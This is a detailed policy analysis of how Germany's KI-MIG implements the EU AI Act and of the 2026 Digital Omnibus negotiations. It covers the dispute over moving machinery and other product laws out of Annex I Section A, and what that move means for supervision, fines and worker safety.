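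The exemption is less clear for public enterprises such as municipal savings banks. Section 17 takes its definition of public bodies from the Federal Data Protection Act, which in many cases treats public enterprises as private when they compete in the market. Treating them the same way under the KI-MIG probably makes sense, since otherwise BaFin could fine private banks but not savings banks for their credit scoring. But Section 17 does not refer to that rule, so a savings bank could dispute a fine.

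### The reference to the 2024 text

Section 15 of the KI-MIG penalises breaches of the AI Act "in the version of 13 June 2024". The Digital Omnibus amended the Act two days before the KI-MIG took effect, so Section 15 has referred to an older version from the start. This probably makes little difference for now.

Fixed references are common in German penalty provisions. The constitution requires a law to make clear what is punishable, and an open reference would let the EU change a German offence without a vote in the Bundestag. The 2024 date was already in the government's bill in March, before the Omnibus was final, and the Bundestag left it unchanged in June.

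The date does not affect the large fines, because they come from Article 99 and follow the AI Act as it now stands. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Breaching these bans can therefore bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover without any change to German law.

Section 15 refers to only four articles of the AI Act, which cover handing over documents, assessing effects on fundamental rights, the information duties of conformity assessment bodies, and explaining decisions. The main changes to the Act are in other provisions. SZA's *KI-Omnibus* (2026), a client note from a German law firm, highlights the boundary with product safety law, the weaker duty on AI skills, the new bans and the relief for small mid-caps. Where the four articles have the same wording in both versions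 of the Act, it doesn't matter which version a court uses.

In the 2024 version of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III applied from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus has postponed them to December 2027. A court would almost certainly not let BaFin fine a bank today for failing to assess the effects of its credit scoring on fundamental rights, although a literal reading of section 15 might allow it. Section 15 only penalises breaches of duties under the AI Act, and the bank does not yet have a duty to make this assessment. German law also requires courts to apply the milder rule if the law changes before they decide.

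The fixed date could matter more after future amendments. If the EU required all employers that use recruitment software to carry out the fundamental rights assessment, the Network Agency could not fine them under section 15 for failing to do so until the Bundestag updated the reference.

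## Germany's push to exempt industrial AI, and the ten states that objected

In spring 2026 the European Parliament wanted the Digital Omnibus to move all the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act from Section A to Section B, and the German government backed the idea. This would have changed the Act far more than the Omnibus ultimately did. The EU would have regulated AI in machines, medical devices, toys and other products through the laws on those products, and most of the AI Act would no longer have applied to it directly.

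### What the move would have changed

Section A contained twelve laws at the time, covering machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and laboratory diagnostics.

A metal press, for example, might use an AI camera to stop when a worker's hand comes too close. After the move, the press's manufacturer would have had to follow only the machinery rules, including any AI requirements the EU had written into them.

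German politicians spoke of "industrial AI", a term that the AI Act does not use and that fits the proposal poorly. The proposal covered toys and hearing aids, which are not industrial AI in any ordinary sense. Software that plans production or predicts when a machine will need repairs is usually not high-risk already, because its errors don't hurt anyone. The proposal would have left Annex III unchanged, so software that monitors factory workers' performance would have remained high-risk.

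### How a request for more time became a request for an exemption

The CDU/CSU and the SPD were already discussing how to make the AI Act more "innovation-friendly" during their coalition talks in March 2025, according to a leaked memo described in Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025). Three months later, in *Verschlankung des AI Acts* (2025), the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI objected specifically to Article 6(1), the rule that makes AI in regulated products high-risk. ZVEI considered the rule unclear and inconsistent in combination with Section A, and thought it was damaging the competitiveness of European industry.

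The government's position paper of 23 October 2025 did not go as far. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government mainly asked to postpone the high-risk duties under both annexes by a year. It also wanted to abolish the assessment of effects on fundamental rights and to extend an exemption for very small firms to all small and medium-sized ones. On product law, it asked for consistent terms, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation sometimes define the same word differently. The demands heise online reported did not include moving product laws to Section B.

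The Commission presented its proposal for the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Germany sent comments in January and again in February, when 21 member states responded to a compromise text. In its February comments, collected in the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), Germany still wanted a fixed delay of twelve months. It also asked for more time to designate its supervisory authorities, or for a standstill period before the Commission opened infringement proceedings. Germany had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating them, and the KI-MIG had only just reached the Bundesrat.

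Also in February, Germany and nine other countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, as Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports. This group is different from the ten states that objected to Germany's position in April, although Spain belonged to both. A government could find the overlap confusing and still want the AI Act to apply to machines.

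The Parliament was more ambitious. Digital Watch reported that the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes the CDU and CSU, wanted to move all industrial sectors to a lighter regime. The liberal Renew group wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to each other. The European Conservatives and Reformers wanted lighter rules for systems unrelated to safety. Together the three groups were close to a majority.

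The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its negotiating position on 13 March, and the Parliament voted on its position on 26 March, according to a chronology on Mondaq. Only the Parliament's version included the move to Section B. By the day of that vote, Germany was pushing for sectoral rules to take precedence over the AI Act, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point in AI law revision*. Germany's position was therefore closer to the Parliament's than to that of the Council, where it has a vote.

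### Merz and Wildberger in Hannover

Chancellor Merz made the demand prominent when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, on 19 April. He promised to work for lighter European AI rules and, if possible, to free industrial AI from the "too narrow corset" of the AI Act, as quoted in heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. He argued that Brussels had planned the rules many years ago without anticipating how widely companies would use AI. He also said industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026).

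Merz's account leaves out Germany's role in shaping those rules. The left-wing daily junge Welt recalled that Germany, France and Italy had secured many exceptions and softer provisions in the last phase of the original negotiations.

A day later, Digital Minister Wildberger told the fair that the Council's proposal did not go far enough (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). He wanted no duplicate requirements for high-risk AI systems, especially in industries that the EU already regulates. Just before that, he had praised the KI-MIG as a one-to-one implementation of EU law without national extras. A government can implement a law faithfully while trying to change it, but the Bundestag was then debating who should inspect AI in Section A products, and the government was trying to empty that section.

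Merz and Wildberger mostly described benefits that the high-risk rules hardly affect. Merz spoke of efficiency, productivity and lower costs, and Wildberger of models that predict machine breakdowns. These uses do not normally make an AI system high-risk. A company may still hesitate to introduce them if it is unsure how an authority would classify them, so ZVEI's complaint about Article 6(1) has some merit. Clearer criteria would address that problem without moving any product law.

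Industry welcomed the chancellor's support. Hartmut Rauen of the machinery association VDMA called the Omnibus the last chance to avoid double regulation of AI in machinery, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. A week before the fair, a group of industry associations had fully endorsed the Parliament's amendment in a joint statement published by the software association BSA.

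### The ten states, Italy and the Commission

Most other governments did not want the change. Press reports in April named ten that objected: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*, from early May, lists six of these (Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain) and adds Hungary. The evidence is thinner for Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania, and more than ten states probably objected.

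Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament* describes a Council working document in which several countries strongly opposed merging the two sections. The Brussels journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* that many governments feared legal uncertainty, though some were flexible about particular sectors. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* that by 23 April governments still largely opposed moving AI rules into sectoral laws but were open to changing which systems count as high-risk.

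The February comments suggest why two of the ten were reluctant. Denmark wanted the Omnibus to remain focused mainly on a targeted extension of deadlines. Austria was sceptical even of an extension and preferred the high-risk requirements to apply as planned, with fines following later, so that authorities could advise companies and demand corrections in the meantime. Both governments saw the Omnibus as a way to help companies comply with the AI Act, whereas the merger would have changed which law companies had to comply with.

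Italy was the only other country Bertuzzi named as backing the Parliament, but it did not favour deregulation in every respect. In February it had opposed removing information from the EU's register about systems that providers classify as not high-risk, because authorities need that information to decide which classifications to check. Germany was also sceptical about removing it.

Neither camp could have blocked a decision alone. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, and a blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The ten objectors have a little under 30 percent, and Germany and Italy together have about 32 percent. Germany also needed more than a blocking minority, because it had to win over enough governments to change the Council's position. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that on 23 April the member states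 rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI.

The Commission also opposed altering the framework, and by early April it was preparing a compromise. Its position was not entirely consistent, because it had proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate reform of medical device law. DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry association, took this as confirmation in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that AI requirements for regulated products belong in sectoral law, and wanted the Commission to treat comparable products the same way. One difference is that lawmakers already revising medical device law can decide at the same time which AI requirements to put into it, whereas the Omnibus would have moved twelve laws at once, in negotiations that had to finish by August.

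### Whether manufacturers face double regulation

The main argument for the move was that manufacturers have to satisfy two laws for the same product. ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) argued that the merger would spare makers of industrial robots and other products a costly double check. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which the European machine tool association CECIMO published in March, similarly warned that overlapping and possibly conflicting documents and assessments would delay certification.

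Manufacturers face two sets of requirements, but "double check" overstates the problem. Article 43 of the AI Act makes the high-risk requirements part of the assessment the product law already prescribes, so the robot maker doesn't need a second certificate. Article 8 lets the manufacturer include the AI Act's tests and documents in those for the product law. industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter from the European federation of industrial trade unions, relies on these provisions to argue that the merger was unnecessary. In Germany, the KI-MIG also leaves both sets of rules to the same product inspectors.

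The remaining burden is harder to dismiss. A manufacturer still has to compare two long legal texts, and where they define a term differently, the manufacturer may be unsure which parts of its machine count as safety components. The body that assesses the machine has to understand AI as well as mechanics. The technical standards that tell engineers in detail how to meet the AI Act's requirements were late. In its draft of the Omnibus, the Commission acknowledged that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

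But these problems did not all require the same remedy. A postponement would allow for the late standards, and both the Parliament and the Council had agreed to one. Aligning the definitions, as Germany had asked in October, would resolve the conflicting terms. The case for moving a law to Section B was strongest where that law already covered AI. The 2023 Machinery Regulation does so to some extent, since it requires outside checks of certain safety components that learn from data. Older product laws that do not mention AI would have needed much more work.

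### What the 319,000 euro figure covers

Supporters of the merger often cited the cost of compliance. In the statement published by CECIMO, the industry associations wrote that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk AI system could face initial costs of up to 319,000 euros, plus up to 150,000 euros a year after that.

The associations attribute these figures only to "the Commission's own analysis". They do not name a study or explain its assumptions, such as how complex the AI system is or whether the company already has a quality management system. The last point matters a great deal because the AI Act requires such a system. A medical device manufacturer already has to run one, while a software start-up that has never made a regulated product would have to build it.

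The figure is a maximum for the whole cost of compliance, and it applies to any high-risk AI system, including recruitment tools that no product law covers. Even if it is right, it does not measure the cost of double regulation. The merger would save a manufacturer only the cost of having two laws instead of one, plus the cost of any AI Act requirements that the EU did not carry over into the product law. The associations did not estimate either amount.

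They also cited "further studies", again unnamed, that put the initial cost at 600,000 euros, including certification and staff, and found that this would cut small firms' profits by 30 to 40 percent. If the percentage refers to a single year, such a firm makes an annual profit of 1.5 to 2 million euros. The 600,000 euro figure is also hard to apply to Section A products, because their AI systems are high-risk only if product law already requires an outside check. The manufacturer would therefore have to pay for certification anyway, though the AI Act can make it more expensive.

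Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, gave a much larger total. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes her as saying that the EU could still avoid up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs. That would cover the maximum initial cost of 319,000 euros for about 97,000 AI systems. In the quoted comments, she does not explain how many systems or years the estimate covers, or which costs she counts as unnecessary.

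In their letter to Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP politician who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, the trade unions asked what concrete evidence showed that Section A placed a disproportionate burden on machinery manufacturers. The published cost figures do not provide that evidence. They make it plausible that high-risk duties are expensive for a small company, but they are of very little use for estimating how much of that expense the merger would have removed.

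### Patients, children and workers

The opponents' main concern was that product laws do not cover the particular risks of AI. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed by the European hospital federation HOPE and 31 other organisations, gives medical devices as its first example. It cites joint guidance in which EU-level groups on AI and medical devices acknowledge that medical device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems.

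Medical device law would still have applied in full. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer has to show that the software is safe and works in patients, whichever section of Annex I lists that law. The AI Act adds more specific duties, such as examining the training data for bias, which might reveal that the data contain too few pictures of dark skin. A thorough clinical evaluation may find the same weakness, but medical device law does not require the company to look for it in the data.

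The EU had recently adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation, whose preamble assumes that the AI Act treats toys as high-risk if they use AI as a safety component and need an outside check. The signatories of the open letter argued that the merger would remove one of the main mechanisms the toy rules rely on. The merger would have left a fairly narrow gap, since many talking toys do not meet both conditions.

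industriAll Europe warned that the merger would exempt AI safety components in machines and protective equipment from the AI Act's requirements, and that automation was already creating new risks in how people and machines interact. The federation asked for a binding clause guaranteeing that workers would not lose protection, and asked whether the Commission had assessed the effects on worker safety. Both requests were reasonable, because supporters of the merger maintained that it would only move the requirements to another law. If that was true, they had little reason to oppose a guarantee of equal protection.

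### Twelve laws instead of one

The opponents also doubted that the merger would simplify anything. The signatories of the letter published by HOPE expected that the EU would have to amend around twelve laws, sector by sector, to restore the AI requirements. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had negotiated the original AI Act for the Parliament, warned of "twelve separate compliance logics", as Bracy reported. German organisations had made much the same objection in an open letter of 11 March, *Offener Brief* (2026), predicting fragmentation and higher burdens for companies in the long run.

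Whether this is true depends on the company. A firm that makes only lifts would have one law to follow and would be unaffected by AI rules for other products, such as toys. A supplier that sells the same camera software to makers of lifts, machines and medical devices might have to meet three different sets of AI requirements. The approach has a precedent, since cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start, but those industries have long had separate approval systems.

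The EU could have avoided fragmentation by copying the AI Act's requirements into every product law, but companies would have saved little because they would have had to do nearly the same work under different laws. Leaving out some requirements would have saved companies more but reduced protection for the people using their products. Supporters of the merger promised both lower costs and equal safety. Only removing real duplication could achieve both, and nobody had published a figure for how much that would save.

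Germany's technical inspection organisations were among the opponents. According to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*, their association, TÜV-Verband, expected a long regulatory vacuum while the EU wrote the new sectoral rules, followed by a patchwork of standards. Its members earn money by checking products, so they benefit from inspection requirements. The doctors and hospitals that signed the letter of 8 April also wanted to keep Section A, but they have no such interest.

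### The Social Democrats' letter

Germany's governing coalition was divided over the government's position. Members of the SPD, a coalition party, wrote to Germany's members of the European Parliament and urged them to oppose changes that would weaken the AI Act's framework. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* summarises a Euractiv report on the letter. The Social Democrats argued that exemptions for individual sectors could make the rules inconsistent and reduce protection, particularly for consumers. They wanted the same safeguards in every sector.

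This put them on the side of the Social Democrats in the European Parliament and against the chancellor they had helped elect. Writing to the MEPs made sense because the amendment came from the Parliament, where German conservatives were among its most important supporters. In Berlin, the SPD had backed the KI-MIG, which assigns supervision of Section A products on the assumption that the AI Act applies to them. The party's position in Brussels therefore fit the German bill better than the chancellor's did.

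### The failed round of 28 April

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April for what many expected to be the decisive round. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* had reported that they had already settled much of the technical detail. The Parliament and the Council also agreed to move the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

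EU countries and lawmakers gave up after twelve hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Bracy reports that the talks broke down at around two in the morning because the Parliament demanded that the product laws be moved and the Council refused. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) also mentions disagreement over the details of a ban on apps that create fake nude pictures, but the two sides were closer on that issue.

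Without an agreement, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. AI in Section A products had until August 2027 even under the original AI Act. The dispute over machines and medical devices therefore put the most immediate pressure on companies that sell other products, such as recruitment or credit scoring software. In March, CECIMO and its co-signatories had suggested solving this with a separate law that would only postpone the deadlines.

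Industry groups reacted differently to the breakdown in negotiations. Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the extra time and explicitly supported Germany's push. Ben Brake of DOT Europe, which represents online platforms, called the breakdown a setback and wanted negotiations to resume quickly.

The politicians blamed each other. Kokalari demanded that the Council show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, spoke of a "coup" by the German part of the EPP together with the far right, and said that companies that had prepared for the rules now faced chaos. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky accused Merz of holding the European legislative process hostage, according to heise online. Merz's support gave the EPP less reason to give way, since the largest member state was on its side, though he did not take part in the negotiations and the Parliament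 had voted for the amendment before he spoke in Hannover.

Germany became more flexible almost immediately. On 30 April Markus Richter, state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, told a meeting of ministers in Cyprus that Germany recommended moving the industrial rules and leaving the rest in Section A. That recommendation was much closer to Merz's request than the Parliament's amendment was, because it would have left toys and presumably medical devices under the AI Act. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, replied that Spain wanted simplification but not deregulation.

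Agence Europe reported that officials had meanwhile been discussing several compromises. The AI Act could give way to a product law only where that law offers equal or better protection. The Commission could publish guidance on combining the two procedures, or lawmakers could classify fewer of the AI systems in products as high-risk. Each would have dealt with some of the overlap without moving all twelve laws. The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal the next morning that removed only machinery from Section A.

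## The machinery compromise and what it changed in the German law

The agreement of 7 May 2026 took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and left the other eleven product laws in Section A. Köver (2026) reported the same day in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that product laws in other sectors would also take precedence over the AI Act where they contain comparable rules on AI. The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

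### What the move means for machines

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes machinery from Section A of Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. If an AI system is high-risk because of its role in a machine, the only parts of the AI Act that now apply to it are the rule that makes it high-risk, a new article on tests in real-world conditions, and the Act's closing provisions, which mostly amend other laws. The articles on regulatory sandboxes will also apply once machinery law contains AI requirements.

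Manufacturers still need the AI Act to find out whether their system is high-risk, because the future AI requirements in machinery law will cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act defines "safety component" independently of product laws. Germany asked for consistent terms in October 2025, but machine builders still have to work with two definitions.

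The lawmakers justified the move by the specific nature of machinery and possible overlaps between the two laws. But they also wrote in the same text that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, so it is unclear why machines needed different treatment from lifts. A better reason is that the Machinery Regulation already covers AI to some extent.

The move also affects consumer products, although Merz had wanted more freedom for industrial AI than for consumer AI. Machinery law covers robotic lawnmowers as well as metal presses. Köver reported that the European consumer organisation BEUC said the special rule for machines weakened consumer protection.

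### How the AI safeguards are to return

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission makes itself, under a power that the Parliament and the Council have given it. The change happens in stages:

1. Until 19 January 2027, the older Machinery Directive applies.
2. On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces it. This law covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity in more detail, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.
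3. The Commission adopts the AI requirements. The Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two.
4. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties also begin for AI in other products.

The Commission has to adopt the requirements by about the start of April 2028 to leave time for an extended objection period. The Omnibus sets no minimum period between their publication and application. Manufacturers could therefore learn the final wording only a few months before they have to comply, even though some machines take years to develop.

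The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has some freedom because the level of protection only has to be "consistent" with the AI Act, whereas the Omnibus uses the stricter word "equivalent" for the other sectors.

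The list does not include the AI Act's duties for deployers. One of these duties requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses companies that make and sell machines, so this duty would not fit into it easily. Other worker protection laws may require something similar, but the Omnibus does not ensure that they do.

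EUROGIP stresses that until the new requirements apply, manufacturers have to meet the general health and safety requirements of machinery law. There are no technical standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

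Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act. Until machinery law has its own standards, authorities must presume that a machine's AI system complies with that law's AI requirements if it meets the AI Act standards. The presumption has little effect until those requirements exist.

### Overlaps in the other product laws

For the eleven laws that remain in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements still apply directly, but the Commission can now limit some of these requirements. It may do so only where the product law gives equal or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts specifying the AI systems and requirements concerned. For instance, if the medical devices law already requires the same quality management as the AI Act, the Commission could exempt manufacturers from that part of the Act.

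BEUC considered this clause a back door for future deregulation, because the Commission can use it without a new legislative procedure. This overstates the risk, since the Commission must meet both conditions, and the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the period. The clause also doesn't let the Commission move a whole law to Section B. However, much depends on how the Commission judges whether two requirements give the same protection, so BEUC has reason to watch this closely.

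The Omnibus also clarifies which systems are high-risk. An AI system that only improves a product's performance or convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, heating software that learns when a household wants warm rooms is not a safety component, but software that controls combustion is one if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission based that draft on the old definition, so the new wording probably confirms the existing interpretation more than it changes it.

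A further change helps makers of wireless products. If a product needs an outside check only because of risks such as radio interference, that requirement no longer makes its AI high-risk. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's risk and quality management with what product law already requires of them.

### What Germany and the ten states got

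Germany got the change it wanted for machines, but in late April it had still wanted to move all the industrial product laws out of Section A. The laws on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay there. Most of the AI Act's requirements for machines are supposed to return in another law by August 2028, so the change will probably only loosen the "corset" that Merz complained about.

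The ten states that had objected kept the AI Act in force for medical devices and toys, the products that had worried many opponents most. The final text also includes all the alternatives to a full move that officials discussed in late April. In return, the objectors had to accept that a product law can leave Section A. Other industries can now cite machinery as a precedent when they ask for the same treatment.

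Overall, the result is closer to the position of the ten than to the Parliament's amendment that Germany had backed. It is less one-sided if we consider the sectors' economic weight, because machine building is one of Germany's most important industries.

During the negotiations, the machine builders' association VDMA wrote that moving the Machinery Regulation could reduce bureaucracy, but that complicated new provisions were putting this at risk. It preferred keeping the original rules to a halfway solution, which might cause even more confusion. The final text has some features of a halfway solution. A manufacturer has to classify its system under the AI Act, may use the AI Act's standards and must then comply with requirements in machinery law that nobody has written yet.

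### How the compromise entered the KI-MIG

The Bundestag's lead committee adapted the KI-MIG on 10 June, six days before the European Parliament voted. It relied on the text the Council had already approved in principle and expected the EU to finish before 2 August.

The changes were necessary because section 2(2) makes product inspectors responsible for the AI Act only where AI is connected with a Section A product. Machinery inspectors therefore lost this role when machinery moved to Section B. The government's bill had let only the supervisors designated in the KI-MIG ask the Coordination and Competence Centre for help, so without a change, an inspector could have asked the Centre about a lift's door sensor but not about a robot's camera.

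Section 5 therefore now separately names the authorities that enforce the Machinery Regulation. They can ask the Centre for help with complex decisions about AI systems built into machines. The Bundestag committee explained that these authorities would need support once the Commission added AI requirements to machinery law, and that they should still be able to get it from the Centre, as originally planned.

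The committee changed section 7, under which the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health supports inspectors with specialist knowledge. The bill had referred to machinery as number 1 in the Annex I list, and the committee replaced this number with a reference to the Machinery Regulation. The institute still supports the inspection of AI in machines, as well as in lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, protective equipment and gas appliances.

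These amendments preserve advice but do not extend the KI-MIG's powers to machinery inspectors. Section 11, for example, expressly allows AI Act supervisors to test systems remotely through programming interfaces. Machinery inspectors have to rely on the general powers in EU product inspection law, which include access to embedded software. The Machinery Regulation also lets authorities request the source code of safety software if they need it. The difference may therefore be small in practice, but manufacturers can more easily dispute remote tests.

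The new federal and Länder committee on AI also has no seats for machinery inspectors as such. This probably matters little, because the Länder authorities that inspect machinery often inspect lifts or pressure equipment too, and can join the committee in that role.

### A forklift before and after

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) use the example of a forklift with AI emergency braking to show what workers could lose. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to stop the vehicle just in time.

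The braking system is clearly a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The Commission's draft guidelines give a very similar example, a camera system that detects people near a robot and triggers a safe stop. Ståhl and Romani fear that a narrower definition could one day exclude AI-supported braking, but the Omnibus definition includes it.

To be high-risk, the system must also require independent assessment under machinery law. According to *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, an article on the website of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, the Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for machinery that uses AI in safety functions. The Regulation's wording is more precise and refers to safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a braking system that the manufacturer trains once and does not change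 after sale. If it doesn't, the system was never going to be high-risk, and the future AI requirements in machinery law will not cover it either.

If the braking system is high-risk, its legal position changes as follows. The middle column combines the original AI Act with the government's KI-MIG bill. These never took effect together, because the Omnibus entered into force before the KI-MIG did.

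| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | Machinery law and, from August 2027, the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Machinery law, with added AI requirements by August 2028 |
| Supervisor | The Land's product inspectors, under machinery law and the AI Act | The same inspectors, under machinery law |
| Check before sale | An outside body checks the system against both laws | An outside body checks the system against machinery law |
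| Orders | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines | Up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover under the AI Act, plus fines under machinery law | Only the fines under German machinery and product safety law |

The biggest change is in the fines. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could have been fined up to 60 million euros for an unsafe braking system. Neither that fine nor the 50,000-euro fines in section 15 of the KI-MIG can apply now. The Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to the member states, and German product safety law has traditionally had much lower maximum fines. A recall of thousands of forklifts would still be expensive, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to make the brakes safe even without the AI Act.

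If the driver wants to complain about the brakes, the KI-MIG's complaints office is no longer the right place, because section 8 covers only breaches of the AI Act. The driver would have to go to the authority that inspects machines.

The Federal Network Agency could still supervise other software in the same forklift. An AI system that rates the driver's performance is high-risk under Annex III, regardless of the move to Section B. Under the original plan, the broad wording of section 2(2) might have left both systems to the product inspectors. The government had defended its model by arguing that one authority should assess a product together with its AI, which is now harder to achieve for machines.

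### Whether workers face a gap until 2028

Trade unions condemned the compromise at once. The ETUC warned on 8 May that AI safety components in industry would no longer have to meet the AI Act's essential requirements. The Estonian union confederation, EAKL, republished the statement as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). industriAll Europe wrote that the move was not a technical adjustment and created a major regulatory gap. Ståhl and Romani argued in August that the safeguards could not wait until 2028.

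The unions are right that machines have no complete set of AI rules at present, but this is mainly because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all products, rather than because machinery moved to Section B. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the duties would not have applied to the forklift before August 2028. The postponement deprives workers of one year of protection compared with the original AI Act.

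The move creates a gap if the Commission is late. The duties for Section A products begin automatically on 2 August 2028, but those for machines begin then only if the Commission has acted. If it hasn't, a lift's door sensor would have to meet the AI requirements while a forklift's emergency brake would not. The EU has already postponed the high-risk rules once, so another delay is a realistic possibility.

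From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. Ståhl and Romani therefore go too far when they write that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. In their example, a forklift fails to brake and nobody can find out why, because there is no record. However, the data required by the Regulation are only for authorities checking whether the machine complies, so a safety representative would not necessarily see them. The Regulation also sets no detailed requirements for the quality of training data, which matter if the system overlooks people who kneel or wear dark clothes.

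The unions still consider the change unnecessary, and the Commission's draft guidelines partly support their view. The guidelines, published in the same month as the deal, describe how manufacturers can meet both sets of requirements within a single compliance framework.

The official answer to the unions is that, under the Omnibus, the new requirements must avoid a legal gap and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This binding instruction makes a severe cut in protection unlikely. It doesn't give workers the firm guarantee that Ståhl and Romani want, because nobody can check whether the requirements follow it until the Commission presents a text.

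The unions also had an earlier reason for distrust. In 2025, several industry associations asked to delay the independent checks of AI under the Machinery Regulation until at least 24 months after the Commission had finished the relevant part of its guide to machinery law. The ETUC strongly opposed the request, and the Omnibus contains no such delay. If the associations had succeeded, the forklift might have come onto the market without being subject to the AI Act's requirements or an independent check of its AI.

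### The delegated act so far

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the delegated act by early December 2026. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that it had launched a proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they may have meant the task that the Omnibus gives it. They asked the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish a timetable with concrete milestones. Early action and a clear timetable would benefit manufacturers as much as workers, because manufacturers have to design their 2028 machines now.

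What Germany will ask for next is less clear. The government could seek relief for more sectors without reopening the AI Act. It can try to influence how far the Commission limits the Act's requirements for the remaining product laws, a decision due by August 2027. It can also support the Commission's separate plan to move medical devices to Section B.

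## What companies in Germany have to do, and what help they get

The AI Act sets almost all the duties of companies in Germany that make or use AI, and these duties are the same across the EU. The KI-MIG adds a few procedural duties and some costs, and it determines what help companies can expect from the Federal Network Agency.

### What applies now and what comes later

The table below shows the AI Act's timetable after the Digital Omnibus. It draws on the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) and on notes by three law firms: the Spanish firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

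| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty to promote AI skills among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models, rules on authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes |
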